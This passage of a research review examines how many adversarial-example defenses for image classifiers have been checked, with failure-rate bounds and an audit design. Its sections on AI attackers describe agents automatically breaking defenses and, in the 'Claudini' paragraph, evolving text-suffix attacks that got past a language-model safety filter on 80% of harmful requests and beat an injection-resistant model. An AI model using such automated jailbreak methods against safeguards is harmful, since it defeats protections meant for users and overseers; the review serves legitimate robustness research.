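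RobustBench covers many more defenses but records far less effort to break most of them. For 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, the table lists no result lower than AutoAttack's.

### Withdrawn papers

RobustBench ranks models, and a model can stay in the table whatever happens to its paper. The published rules provide for removal only when an entry is unverified and its authors never supply the model. They don't cover withdrawn or rejected papers, and no row in the April 2026 tables is marked as withdrawn. Two CIFAR-10 entries list their venue as "OpenReview, Sep 2019", which doesn't show whether a conference accepted the paper.

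In practice, entries have stayed on the leaderboard. Of the 61 defended models in the CIFAR-10 table printed in the 2021 RobustBench paper, 59 were still listed in April 2026. The other two had been replaced by newer, slightly more robust models from the same paper as the originals. The networks with almost no robustness all stayed, which makes the table a better record of failures than one that dropped them. But the table doesn't show whether authors still stand behind a defense.

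Figures can also change without explanation. The text of the 2021 paper and the website both give 7.40% as the best known accuracy of k-winners-take-all, but the paper's printed table gives 7.15%. If both figures come from valid attacks on the same model, the best known accuracy should be the lower one.

### Which defenses never get in

The admission rules affect any failure rate computed from the leaderboard. Athalye's group tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, and RobustBench's rules would exclude seven of them. Thermometer encoding, random resizing, stochastic activation pruning and Guo's transformations are ineligible, as noted earlier. So are Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, which search for a replacement picture each time, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which recognizes adversarial examples but is not a classifier. The other two, Mądry's adversarial training and cascade adversarial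 training, are the ones whose claims held. A leaderboard with these rules would therefore have listed two defenses, neither of them broken, while Athalye's group counted seven broken defenses.

The maintainers, Croce and colleagues, acknowledge this drawback but say they considered reliable evaluation more important than accepting every kind of defense. No standard test works well on the excluded kinds, so admitting them would risk listing figures that are far too high. The maintainers also acknowledge that the rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded methods, and they promise to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist. As of May 2026, the project's instructions still list all three rules.

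These rules make sense for a ranking, since a wrong figure near the top misleads everyone who builds on it. But they also exclude many of the defenses most likely to fail, which skews a count of failures. The models that qualify aren't a random sample either. Most come from papers at leading conferences, and authors who suspect that AutoAttack will break their defense have little reason to submit it.

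The downloadable collection is even more selective. It has 75 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, according to the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. Some authors did not want their models included, and the maintainers have not yet added others. The 23 missing models include the 14 lowest-ranked, and the least robust downloadable defense has 41.44% robust accuracy. A researcher who tests a new attack on every downloadable model will therefore test it on none of the near-zero defenses.

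## How many defenses exist and how many have been checked

Batch tests, lists and leaderboards cover only the defenses that somebody chose to test or submit. Nobody has directly counted all the published defenses, but the best available estimate is 1,652 papers up to early 2025. The known checks cover about 115 to 150 papers, less than a tenth of that estimate.

### Lists of every paper on the subject

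Carlini's website has a list of all arXiv papers about adversarial examples. In a reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) described the arXiv list as unfiltered and more than 1,000 papers long. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, it had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. It therefore grew by an average of about 180 papers a month.

A research group at Waseda University in Tokyo continues the list automatically. Every week a program collects new arXiv papers, and a classifier trained on Carlini's entries gives each one a percentage score based on its words. Words that are common in that paper but rare in others get more weight. The group's page shows every paper that scores at least 40%. By September 1, 2026, it had 2,806 papers submitted since mid-September 2025, bringing the total for the two lists to 16,503.

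On papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one about 99.8% of the time. But papers on other subjects outnumber relevant ones by roughly 60 to one in a collection that Carlini and colleagues searched. If 0.5% of the papers on other subjects got past the cutoff, the list would have about 30 of them for every 100 relevant papers.

Both lists cover everything written about adversarial examples, including attacks, so neither is a count of defenses. The ten highest-scoring papers from August 2026 are a typical mix. Judging by their titles, two present attacks, one is a benchmark, one is about fault tolerance, and two deal with malware and network intrusion. The other four appear to propose defenses, but one is for federated learning, in which many devices train a network together, and another is for finding objects in aerial pictures.

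The lower part of the list includes papers with little connection to the subject. A paper on firewalls that detect malicious database commands and one on predicting faults in aircraft engines both scored 73%. Many others are about attacks on language models. A higher cutoff wouldn't solve the problem, because some real defenses score lower than these papers. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, for example, scored 59%.

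Lorenz (2024) keeps a similar list and offers the data, including abstracts, for download. Its columns give only the date, title, authors and link, so someone would have to read the abstracts to find the defenses.

### From 612,495 papers to 46

Carlini and colleagues did this kind of sorting to build AutoAdvExBench, because they needed defenses that an AI model could run and attack.

| Step | Papers left | Share kept |
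|---|---|---|
| Collect arXiv papers from the past ten years | 612,495 | – |
| A simple word-based classifier picks those on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, picks possible defenses | 1,652 | About 16% |
| The team keeps distinct defenses with public code | 211 | 13% |
| The team gets the code to run | 46 | 22% |

The team had GPT-4o include doubtful cases so that it would miss few defenses, and accepted a fairly high share of false positives. So 1,652 is probably higher than the number of defenses on arXiv at the time. It could still be too low for the whole field, since some papers never appear on arXiv.

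The next step removed 1,441 papers, far more than the last one. The team dropped papers that didn't link to code, papers that weren't certainly defenses, and papers too similar to others in the collection. It doesn't report how many papers each requirement removed, so only the 211 are certain to be defenses. The 1,441 could include more than a thousand published defenses that are hard for outsiders to test because they lack code, or they could be mostly false positives and near-copies, in which case the field is much smaller than it looks.

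Conference submissions suggest that the larger figure is plausible. Carlini estimated in 2020 that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 defenses. At that rate, the three would receive 1,050 to 2,100 defense submissions in seven years. Many of those would be resubmissions of rejected papers, but other conferences and journals publish defenses too.

The final step removed 165 papers whose code the team could not run after a few hours of work on each. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. An outsider who wants to test one of these defenses may first have to repair or rewrite its code. The team stresses that such a failure doesn't mean the paper is wrong.

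The final figure is slightly uncertain because the benchmark's published list has 46 rows but only 44 different papers. Two papers, one on nearest-neighbor classification and one on label smoothing, appear twice.

### The checked fraction

Carlini and colleagues mention "over thirty" known breaks, and dividing that by 1,652 gives about 2%. This understates the fraction of defenses that have been checked, because it leaves out those that outsiders tested and failed to break.

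A better numerator includes all the outside tests, whatever their results, and counts each paper once:

- The six batch tests cover about 73 papers. One of these, Buffer Zones, was the testers' own defense, so 72 count as checks.
- RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table covers 67 papers, and its CIFAR-100 table adds no others.
- At least seven papers are in both groups, including those by Mądry, Mustafa and Kang. If all 35 papers from the AutoAttack study are on the leaderboard, the overlap rises to 36. The two groups together therefore contain between 103 and 132 papers.
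- Outside attacks on individual defenses add at least 11 papers. Four are on RobustML's lists: defensive distillation, pixel deflection, the guided denoiser and adversarial logit pairing. Four more are MagNet, feature squeezing, ensemble adversarial training and Sabre. Carlini attacked another two, known as honeypots and AI-Guardian, in 2020 and 2023.
- The eleventh is diffusion purification, which cleans each input with an image generator that works by removing noise. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of nine sources on robustness testing, reports that its robustness collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

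These total 114 to 143 papers. The AI attackers described below may add as many as five more, so the overall total is roughly 115 to 150.

Talluri says the AutoAttack study found overestimates in more than 50 defenses, but that is a count of trained models, so it can't be added to a count of papers. Talluri also says most of the overestimates were larger than 10 percentage points, but only about a quarter of the models without randomness had overestimates that large.

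The fraction of defenses that have been checked also depends on how many exist. The table shows three possible totals. The smallest is the total if half of the papers that GPT-4o labeled as defenses weren't defenses. The largest is the total if defenses make up about 16.5% of the 16,503 papers on the lists by Carlini and Waseda, the same share as in the roughly 10,000 papers that GPT-4o sorted.

| Assumed number of defense papers | With 30 known breaks | With 115 checked papers | With 150 checked papers |
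|---|---|---|---|
| 826 | 3.6% | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| 1,652 | 1.8% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 2,700 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 5.6% |

The largest assumption is probably too high for image classifiers, since so many recent papers are about language models. The count of checked papers is also certainly incomplete, because nobody indexes attack papers by the defenses they test. But the omissions would have to be very large to change the conclusion. For a quarter of the 1,652 papers to have had an outside check, the count would have to be missing at least 260 checked papers.

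Coverage is also very uneven. Athalye and colleagues tested nine of the 12 or 13 defenses they identified at ICLR 2018, or about 70% to 75%. Defenses that no conference accepted are hardly ever checked, because attackers have little reason to spend weeks on them. Carlini wrote in 2020 that many defenses on arXiv have obvious flaws and never get accepted, and that this didn't worry him. Such papers add to the total number of defenses but hardly ever to the number checked, so the checked fraction must be higher at leading conferences than overall.

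### Whether one check can cover many papers

When Carlini and colleagues chose defenses for their benchmark, they assumed that an attack on one variant of adversarial training would work on the rest. If they were right, having checked only a small fraction of defenses might be less worrying than it looks.

The effect on the count could be large. Suppose that 660 of the 1,652 papers are variants of adversarial training, and that outsiders have checked 60 of the other 992. If a thorough check of one variant counted for all of them, the checked fraction would be 720 out of 1,652, or 44%. (The 660 is invented, as nobody has published the real number.)

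Variants of adversarial training can reasonably be treated alike because they change a network's parameters but add nothing that could block the gradient, so the usual attacks normally work. The AutoAttack study included many such variants, and the typical model in it lost only about four points of robust accuracy.

Training details can affect how reliable a network's measured accuracy is, even among networks trained with the same method. Talluri describes research on TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for unmodified and adversarial pictures. TRADES masks gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight between the two terms. Testing one variant also doesn't establish the accuracy of another, since variants on RobustBench can differ by more than 20 points.

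Nobody needs to invent a new attack for each variant of a defense, but each trained model still needs its own standard test. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours to test one medium-sized network. At that rate, testing 660 models would take about 325 days on one graphics processor, or about a month on ten. Getting the models would be harder, since many authors never released them.

The other defenses take much more work to check because each may need its own attack. Carlini and three colleagues spent two months on thirteen defenses. If all four worked full time, that is about 0.6 person-months per defense, and checking 930 more at that rate would take nearly 50 person-years.

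Authors could do more of the checking themselves, but Carlini points out that they have little reason to. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Reviewers can't make up for this, because too few of them know how to evaluate a defense.

### An AI attacker that works in four steps

AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code and act on the results, can break defenses. For each defense, the agent can get the source code, a working way to run it, 1,000 pictures and the limit on how much each picture may change. It has to return a changed version of every picture. A program then measures the defense's accuracy on the changed pictures, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

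Three language models broke no defenses when they had to write the attack in one go, even with eight attempts each. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three defenses between them. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that divides the job into four steps. The table shows how far the agent got on the 51 real-world implementations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

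| Step | What the agent has to produce | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | A program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label | 31 |
| Differentiable version | The same program with a usable gradient | 22 |
| Single-step attack | One step along the gradient, to test whether its direction is useful | 13 |
| Full attack | Many small steps, as in projected gradient descent | 11 |

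Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before the agent attacked the defense. Many defenses alter the picture with complicated ordinary code, which the agent could not turn into the form it needed. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct program but didn't recognize that it was correct, because the outputs differed slightly between runs.

At the second step, nearly all the failures involved a component with no obvious differentiable replacement. In one case, the agent wrapped the whole component in a block and made up a gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. The gradient was no longer zero, but it did not indicate which pixels to change. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

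The agent did much better on the 24 simplified implementations from Google's self-study course. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a slightly older model, broke 18 of them, or 75%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13, although it did best on the real code. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

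These results date from March 2025. In the conference version, published that July, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations. Several agents together broke 37% of the real implementations (about 19 of the 51) and 87% of the simplified ones.

### What the 2025 agents broke and what they missed

In the March results, at least one agent broke 14 of the 51 real implementations. Three of these were implementations of mixup inference and two were versions of Sabre, so the 14 come from about 11 papers. People had already broken the defenses from at least six of those papers, including MagNet and k-winners-take-all, so the agents added at most five to the number of checked defenses.

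Carlini and colleagues warn that even a successful attack does not definitively break a defense, because they may have simplified the method or chosen poor settings when they prepared it for the benchmark. Their copy of a purification method called DISCO labels only 8.9% of unmodified pictures correctly, which is almost certainly not how DISCO was meant to work. To record a break, someone would have to repeat the attack on the original model, with the limit from the original paper. The agent's changed pictures are still useful for this, since anyone can feed them to that model.

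The failures are weaker evidence than the successes. One way to judge them is to look at how the agents did on defenses that people had already broken:

- Every agent that produced a result for the purification method by Yoon and colleagues left its accuracy at about 85%. Attacks by Croce, Gowal and colleagues had reduced the method to 33.7%.
- No agent produced a working attack on adversarial logit pairing, although Engstrom's group had cut the released network's accuracy to 0.6% or less.
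- Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the first version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1% and the third from 87.9% to 18.6%. No agent got the second version below 99%, although Carlini had broken it by changing one line.

Someone who took the agents' failures as evidence of robustness would have been wrong about all three.

In 2025, one attempt on a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At those prices, one attempt on each of the 1,652 papers would have cost about $850 to $6,200, if all of them had come with working code.

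### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on AutoAdvExBench. The newest model in the public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2026. Talluri's April 2026 review also uses the early 2025 figures. The 37% from July 2025 is best read as a minimum for what agents can do now, because newer models have done far better on related tasks.

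*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of 33 known attacks on language models and had them write better ones. These attacks add a short string of text to an input to force a particular output. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, then wrote and tested a new attack. After 100 rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, the best attack got past a safety filter on 80% of 40 harmful requests not used to develop it, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another attack succeeded every time against a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automatic tuning.

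The agents had few new ideas. Most of the improvement came from combining parts of known attacks and adjusting their settings, and the agents did much worse without the library. The lack of new ideas may not be a serious limitation for old image defenses, because Tramèr and colleagues also relied on existing tools, and the hard part was working out which one each defense needed.

*Claudini* is less informative about the steps where most of the 2025 agents failed. Its targets were working models with usable gradients, so the agents didn't have to repair old code or make a defense differentiable. *ExploitGym* (2026) provides some evidence that 2026 models can handle difficult real-world code, since Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. If agents could also repair research code, some of the 165 defenses that the benchmark team gave up on after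 a few hours would become testable.

For a defense with no public code, an agent would have to implement it from the paper's description. The authors could then object, as Kannan's team did, that the attack was on a different model. An automated check of all 1,652 papers would therefore leave many disputed results.

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should at least withstand attacks developed by agents in this way. This would help with the incentive problem Carlini describes, because reviewers could run the agent themselves. But a defense may pass only because that particular agent wasn't able to break it.

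Testers could estimate how often this happens by including defenses that people have already broken and counting how many the agent fails to break. However, a model may have read the published attacks during training. This hardly mattered in 2025, because the agents did not do significantly better even when given the attack paper. A stronger model could repeat the published attack, so a fair test would need defenses whose breaks are still unpublished.

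## What failure rate the counts support

Among the defenses that outsiders have checked, between 20% and 70% failed, depending on what counts as a break. Among all published defenses, the share that would fail could be anything from about 2% to 98%, because outsiders have checked so few of them.

### Bounds on the overall rate

Let N be the number of published defenses, n the number that outsiders have checked, and k the number of those that broke. The failure rate among checked defenses is k/n. The overall rate also depends on the N − n defenses that nobody has checked. If all of them are sound, the overall rate is k/N. If all of them would break, it is (k + N − n)/N. Whatever the truth about the unchecked papers,

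k/N ≤ overall failure rate ≤ (k + N − n)/N.

The table uses the previous section's estimates of 1,652 published papers and 115 to 150 checked ones. The smallest value of k comes from the "over thirty" breaks that Carlini, Rando and colleagues mention. The batch tests, with repeats removed, and the attacks on single defenses together give about 50 papers with a defense that failed by a wide margin, usually more than 10 points below the claim. If any drop below the claim counts, the total is about 80.

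| Checked (n) | Broken (k) | Rate among checked | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 30 | 26% | 1.8% | 94.9% |
| 115 | 50 | 43% | 3.0% | 96.1% |
| 115 | 80 | 70% | 4.8% | 97.9% |
| 150 | 30 | 20% | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| 150 | 50 | 33% | 3.0% | 93.9% |
| 150 | 80 | 53% | 4.8% | 95.8% |

The gap between the two bounds is always (N − n)/N, the share of papers that nobody has checked. That is 93 percentage points with 115 checked papers and 91 with 150. Finding more breaks among the papers already checked would raise both bounds equally, leaving the gap unchanged. To narrow it to 20 points, outsiders would have to check about 1,322 papers in total. Even if only 826 of the papers propose defenses, 150 checks and 50 breaks still put the overall rate between 6% and 88%.

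The upper bound also depends on treating the n − k unbroken defenses as robust, but some of them may fall to a better attack, as the MeanSparse models did after AutoAttack had tested them. Strictly, the bounds apply to the share of defenses that would fail a check like those carried out so far. The lower bound is safer because a valid break of a particular model is permanent.

The rate among checked defenses also depends on which tests count as checks. Excluding the papers that only RobustBench has tested leaves about 83 checked papers, and 50 wide-margin failures are 60% of those, compared with 33% to 43% when the RobustBench-only papers are included. Eleven of the 50 come from attacks on single defenses. Researchers seldom publish such attacks when they fail, so 60% is probably too high for the defenses that people have attacked.

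The bounds become informative when testers cover most of a small group. Of the 12 or 13 defenses at ICLR 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine and broke seven, one of them partly. The failure rate for that conference was therefore between 58% and 83% if it accepted 12 defenses, or between 54% and 85% if 13. These bounds don't require sampling theory, because the study covered every accepted defense of the kind it set out to test.

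### Confidence limits for the batches

Testers could also learn about the whole field from a small sample, if they drew it at random. Suppose a share p of all defenses would break. The chance that m randomly drawn defenses all break is pᵐ. A one-sided 95% lower limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/m).

For the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, m = 13 and the limit is 79%. Adding the ten detectors from 2017 gives 23 failures out of 23 and a limit of 88%. If these defenses had been drawn at random, we could reasonably conclude that more than three quarters of all defenses fail.

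Tramèr and colleagues write that they selected each of the thirteen defenses because it clearly illustrated some concept, and Carlini, one of the four attackers, says they "looked interesting". The thirteen are therefore not a random sample.

A moderate preference for weak targets would undermine the 79% limit. Suppose that half of all defenses are breakable and that attackers are four times as likely to choose a breakable one as a sound one. Each chosen defense then has an 80% chance of being breakable, and the chance that all thirteen are breakable is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. By the same 5% standard, the result is compatible with an overall failure rate of 50%. Nobody knows whether the group had such a preference or how strong it was, and the group picked some of its targets because they looked strong.

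### Failure rates by class

An overall rate mixes different kinds of defense. The 49 deterministic models in the AutoAttack study are the best data for separating them, because Croce and Hein ran the same test on each and list the original claims. The table sorts the models by the main idea of the paper they come from. The first class is adversarial training, including its many variants. The second is new mechanisms, which include changes to the architecture, the loss or the network's internal representations. The third is networks trained so that a verifier can prove their robustness.

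| Rule for a break | Adversarial training (34 models) | New mechanisms (13 models) | Trained for certificates (2 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the claim | 34 (100%) | 12 (92%) | 2 (100%) |
| More than 10 points below the claim | 5 (15%) | 8 (62%) | 0 |
| Below half of clean accuracy | 11 (32%) | 10 (77%) | 0 |
| Below 1% accuracy | 0 | 5 (38%) | 0 |

The median drop was 3.6 points for adversarial training and 15.2 for new mechanisms. The two classes have about the same failure rate under the first rule, but new mechanisms have a much higher one under all the other rules.

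The sorting involves judgment. Five of the 13 models in the middle column come from three papers that keep an ordinary network and change how it learns, for example by penalizing a sharply curved loss. None of the five lost more than 10 points. Counting them with adversarial training would raise the failure rate for new mechanisms under the ten-point rule from 8 out of 13 to 8 out of 8, and lower the rate for adversarial training to 5 out of 39. The models also aren't independent, since four of the eight failures come from two papers by Pang and colleagues.

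The five adversarially trained models with large drops come from four papers and lost between 23 and 40 points. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone left them with 57% to 71% accuracy, while all four attacks together left 27% to 37%. But on Mądry's network, the cross-entropy attack alone came within a point of the full result. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network that resists the usual cross-entropy attack much better than it resists others.

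These five are also the only adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 whose clean accuracy (the share of unmodified pictures labeled correctly) was at least 89.9%. None of the others lost more than 6 points. In 2020, a paper that claimed both unusually high clean accuracy and high robustness deserved extra suspicion. That combination is no longer a reliable warning sign, because the top-ranked network on RobustBench has both.

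For test-time defenses, two rules for counting failures give the same total but pick out mostly different defenses. All nine that Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested fell below their claims. Five dropped by more than 10 points, and five were no better than the network they were built on, but only one defense, by Alfarra and colleagues, is in both groups. The other four with large drops added a little robustness to networks that had little or none, while the other four without a gain slightly weakened networks that were already robust.

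### Certified defenses

The batch tests contain little evidence about certificates. Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers with provable claims, and the two certificate-trained models in the AutoAttack study both classify handwritten digits. One of them has a proven accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. If the proof and the code are correct, no future attack can lower that figure by more than 0.64 points.

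The code is the weaker part, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, demonstrated. Proofs of robustness normally assume exact real numbers, whereas a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds the rest. Consider a linear classifier that assigns one of two labels according to the sign of w·x + b. Its certified radius, the distance within which no change can alter the label, is

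R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

This formula is exact, but rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. An adversarial example may then lie inside the region certified as safe.

To search for such examples, Jin and colleagues find the direction in which the label changes soonest, move the input in that direction by the computed radius, and then try many nearby values that the computer can represent. An ordinary gradient attack would miss these examples because it explores too large a space and rounding errors don't follow the gradient.

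The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15% for a neural network with certificates from a prominent verifier. The correct rate is zero for all three. These figures come from a weaker test, which measures the size of the change to the input with ordinary rounded arithmetic. The attack still succeeded, but less often, when the test used a guaranteed upper limit on that size.

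This result could be counted as a broken defense, because a certificate is a claim that there are no exceptions, and a single valid example refutes it. But some of the changes were smaller than the certified radius only in the thirteenth decimal place. Errors that small would hardly affect accuracy at a fixed limit such as 8/255, so they are no reason to group certificates with the defenses that fell from 60% to zero. Larger errors also occur. Jin and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the radius as a safety margin and found that attacks could still succeed. They propose a repair that keeps the proof but changes the arithmetic, so that the program computes a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result.

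### Whether to presume that a new defense is broken

People often cite the record of broken defenses as a reason to distrust the next one. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the defenses that outsiders checked turned out to be broken.
2. The checked defenses are typical of published defenses.
3. A new defense is like the earlier ones.
4. A successful test by the authors themselves is weak evidence that their defense works.

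The conclusion is that a new defense is probably broken until outsiders have tested it.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues supported the first premise in their 2019 guide to evaluation, writing that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". The group included Mądry, whose own defense had held up, so the view was not limited to people who attack defenses. They cite 17 attack papers, which cannot have covered most of the defenses on arXiv if there were already hundreds. Their statement more plausibly describes the well-known defenses that attackers had tried to break. In the counts above, 53% to 70% of checked papers had some drop below the claim, so the premise is true if any drop is a break. If a break requires a wide margin, the share is 33% to 43% and the premise is false, unless one leaves out the leaderboard or looks only at new mechanisms.

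The least certain part is whether the checked defenses are typical. Tramèr and colleagues could get the source code for every defense they tested, while many of the 1,652 candidate papers may have no public code. Authors who share code may also be more careful, in which case the unchecked defenses would be worse. Defenses that no conference accepted may be worse too, since Carlini says many of them have obvious flaws. But the unchecked defenses could also be better, because attackers may prefer targets that look breakable, and many unchecked papers are probably minor variants of adversarial training, which seldom fail badly. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

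The third premise depends on whether defenses have improved. Carlini wrote in 2020 that he did not know. Authors had begun to attack their own defenses, which he considered a big improvement, but the defenses still failed for the same reasons as before. His post predates the wide use of AutoAttack, and the failure rates in this section come mostly from defenses published between 2017 and 2022. Authors can now find many of the old mistakes by running AutoAttack, which is free, so the robustness of a new defense that has passed it is less likely to be grossly overestimated than that of a 2019 defense tested only with its authors' own attack.

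How much less likely depends on the kind of defense. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard test is accurate for most models that meet RobustBench's admission rules, though they acknowledge possible exceptions. The CIFAR-10 table fits their view, since later evaluations have lowered only four of its 98 AutoAttack results by more than one point. But most of the other results have no record of a serious attempt to lower them, and the argument doesn't cover defenses that the rules exclude.

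RobustBench's case is compatible with the 2019 statement by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. They were writing about the claims in defense papers, while RobustBench remeasures accuracy with a stronger test, so the original claims can be unreliable even if the new measurements are mostly sound.

The fourth premise has the best support. By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers in the 2020 batch included the authors' own adaptive attack, and all ten defenses still failed. He was most worried that the authors argued at length that their results did not come from gradient masking, which makes the attack's search harder, when in every case they did. An author's denial of gradient masking is therefore weak evidence without an outside test.

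An invented example shows how little a weak test changes the odds. Suppose that 60% of new defenses are broken, that sound defenses always pass their authors' tests, and that broken ones pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the defense is broken is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 57%.

If an expert outsider would miss only 20% of broken defenses, passing the outsider's test would lower the chance that a defense is broken from 60% to 23%. Authors rarely publish a defense that fails their own test, so a reader learns almost nothing from learning that a published defense passed it.

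Carlini writes that reviewers tend to reject papers that claim robustness only against a restricted attacker and to accept those that claim very high accuracy against every kind of attacker. He considers basically all of the papers with such sweeping claims to be wrong. If he is right, the breadth of a paper's claim is a better guide to whether its defense will fail than the average failure rate is, and readers have less reason to presume failure when the claim is narrow.

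Together, the premises support the presumption that a new mechanism with no certificate, tested only by its authors, is more likely than not to fall well short of its claim. For a variant of adversarial training, the better presumption is that the claimed accuracy is a few points too high. A claimed improvement of one or two points deserves more doubt than the total accuracy, because an error of that size can erase the improvement, as it did for MeanSparse.

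Another argument for caution doesn't depend on a failure rate. Because a defense has to withstand every attack, the burden of proof would rest with the defender even if every earlier defense had held. This justifies calling an untested defense unproven, but calling it probably broken is a prediction that needs evidence about how often such defenses fail.

### How to design a random audit

A random audit would supply that evidence. Its organizers would fix a list of defense papers, draw some of them by lot, and have experts attack each one under its own threat model. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the number of defenses needed is about

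n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

The required number of defenses is largest when p is one half, so a planner who doesn't know p should use that value. A margin of ten points then requires n₀ = 96.04 defenses. Because the pool of defenses is finite, the organizers can divide n₀ by 1 + (n₀ − 1)/N, which for N = 1,652 gives 91 after rounding up. With the same correction, a margin of five points would require 312.

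The list of 1,652 papers contains false positives, which the organizers can discard because they are not part of the population. If half of the papers were false positives, the audit would need 87 real defenses and would have to draw about 174 papers to find them. Estimating separate failure rates for adversarial training and new mechanisms, each with a ten-point margin, would take close to 90 defenses per class. A paper can propose several defenses, so the organizers should also decide in advance how to choose which one to test, for instance by a second random draw.

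If the AutoAdvExBench team's experience is a guide, only about a fifth of the defenses will have code that runs after a few hours of work. Replacing every defense that doesn't run with the next one on the list would make the audit measure the failure rate of defenses with well-maintained code. Counting the defenses that don't run as broken would also be wrong, because outdated software is not evidence of poor robustness.

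The organizers should keep these defenses in the sample and report them as untested. If b defenses break and u remain untested out of n drawn, the failure rate in the sample lies between b/n and (b + u)/n, as with the bounds for the whole field. If only 20 of the 91 run and 11 of those break, the rate in the sample is between 12% and 90%, a range so wide that it is almost useless. If all but nine run and 50 break, the range is 55% to 65%, or about 45% to 74% with sampling error included.

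Most of the effort should therefore go into making old defenses run. The organizers could set a time limit for each defense, such as two weeks, in which they first try to repair the code, then ask the authors for help, and finally rebuild the defense from the paper. Results for rebuilt defenses should go in a separate column, because the authors may dispute them. A rebuilt version would be harder to dismiss if it reproduced the published accuracy both on clean inputs and under the original attack.

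An audit can only undercount failures, since some defenses that survive it will be breakable. Two teams working separately could estimate how many breakable defenses an audit misses. If one team breaks 45 defenses, the other breaks 40, and 36 are on both lists, the estimated number of breakable defenses is 45 × 40 / 36 = 50. Together the teams found 49, so they probably missed about one. This calculation assumes that every breakable defense is equally hard to break. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

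The organizers should publish the list, the sampling method and the attack budget before they start, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient defense later. They should also report enough figures for each defense to let readers calculate the failure rate under any of the four rules.

At the pace of the 2020 batch, one team would need about 56 person-months to attack 91 defenses, plus the work of getting them to run. AI agents could make the first attempt, since by July 2025 they had broken 37% of the real-world defenses in the benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues. Human experts would then confirm each success against the original model and attack every defense the agents had failed to break.
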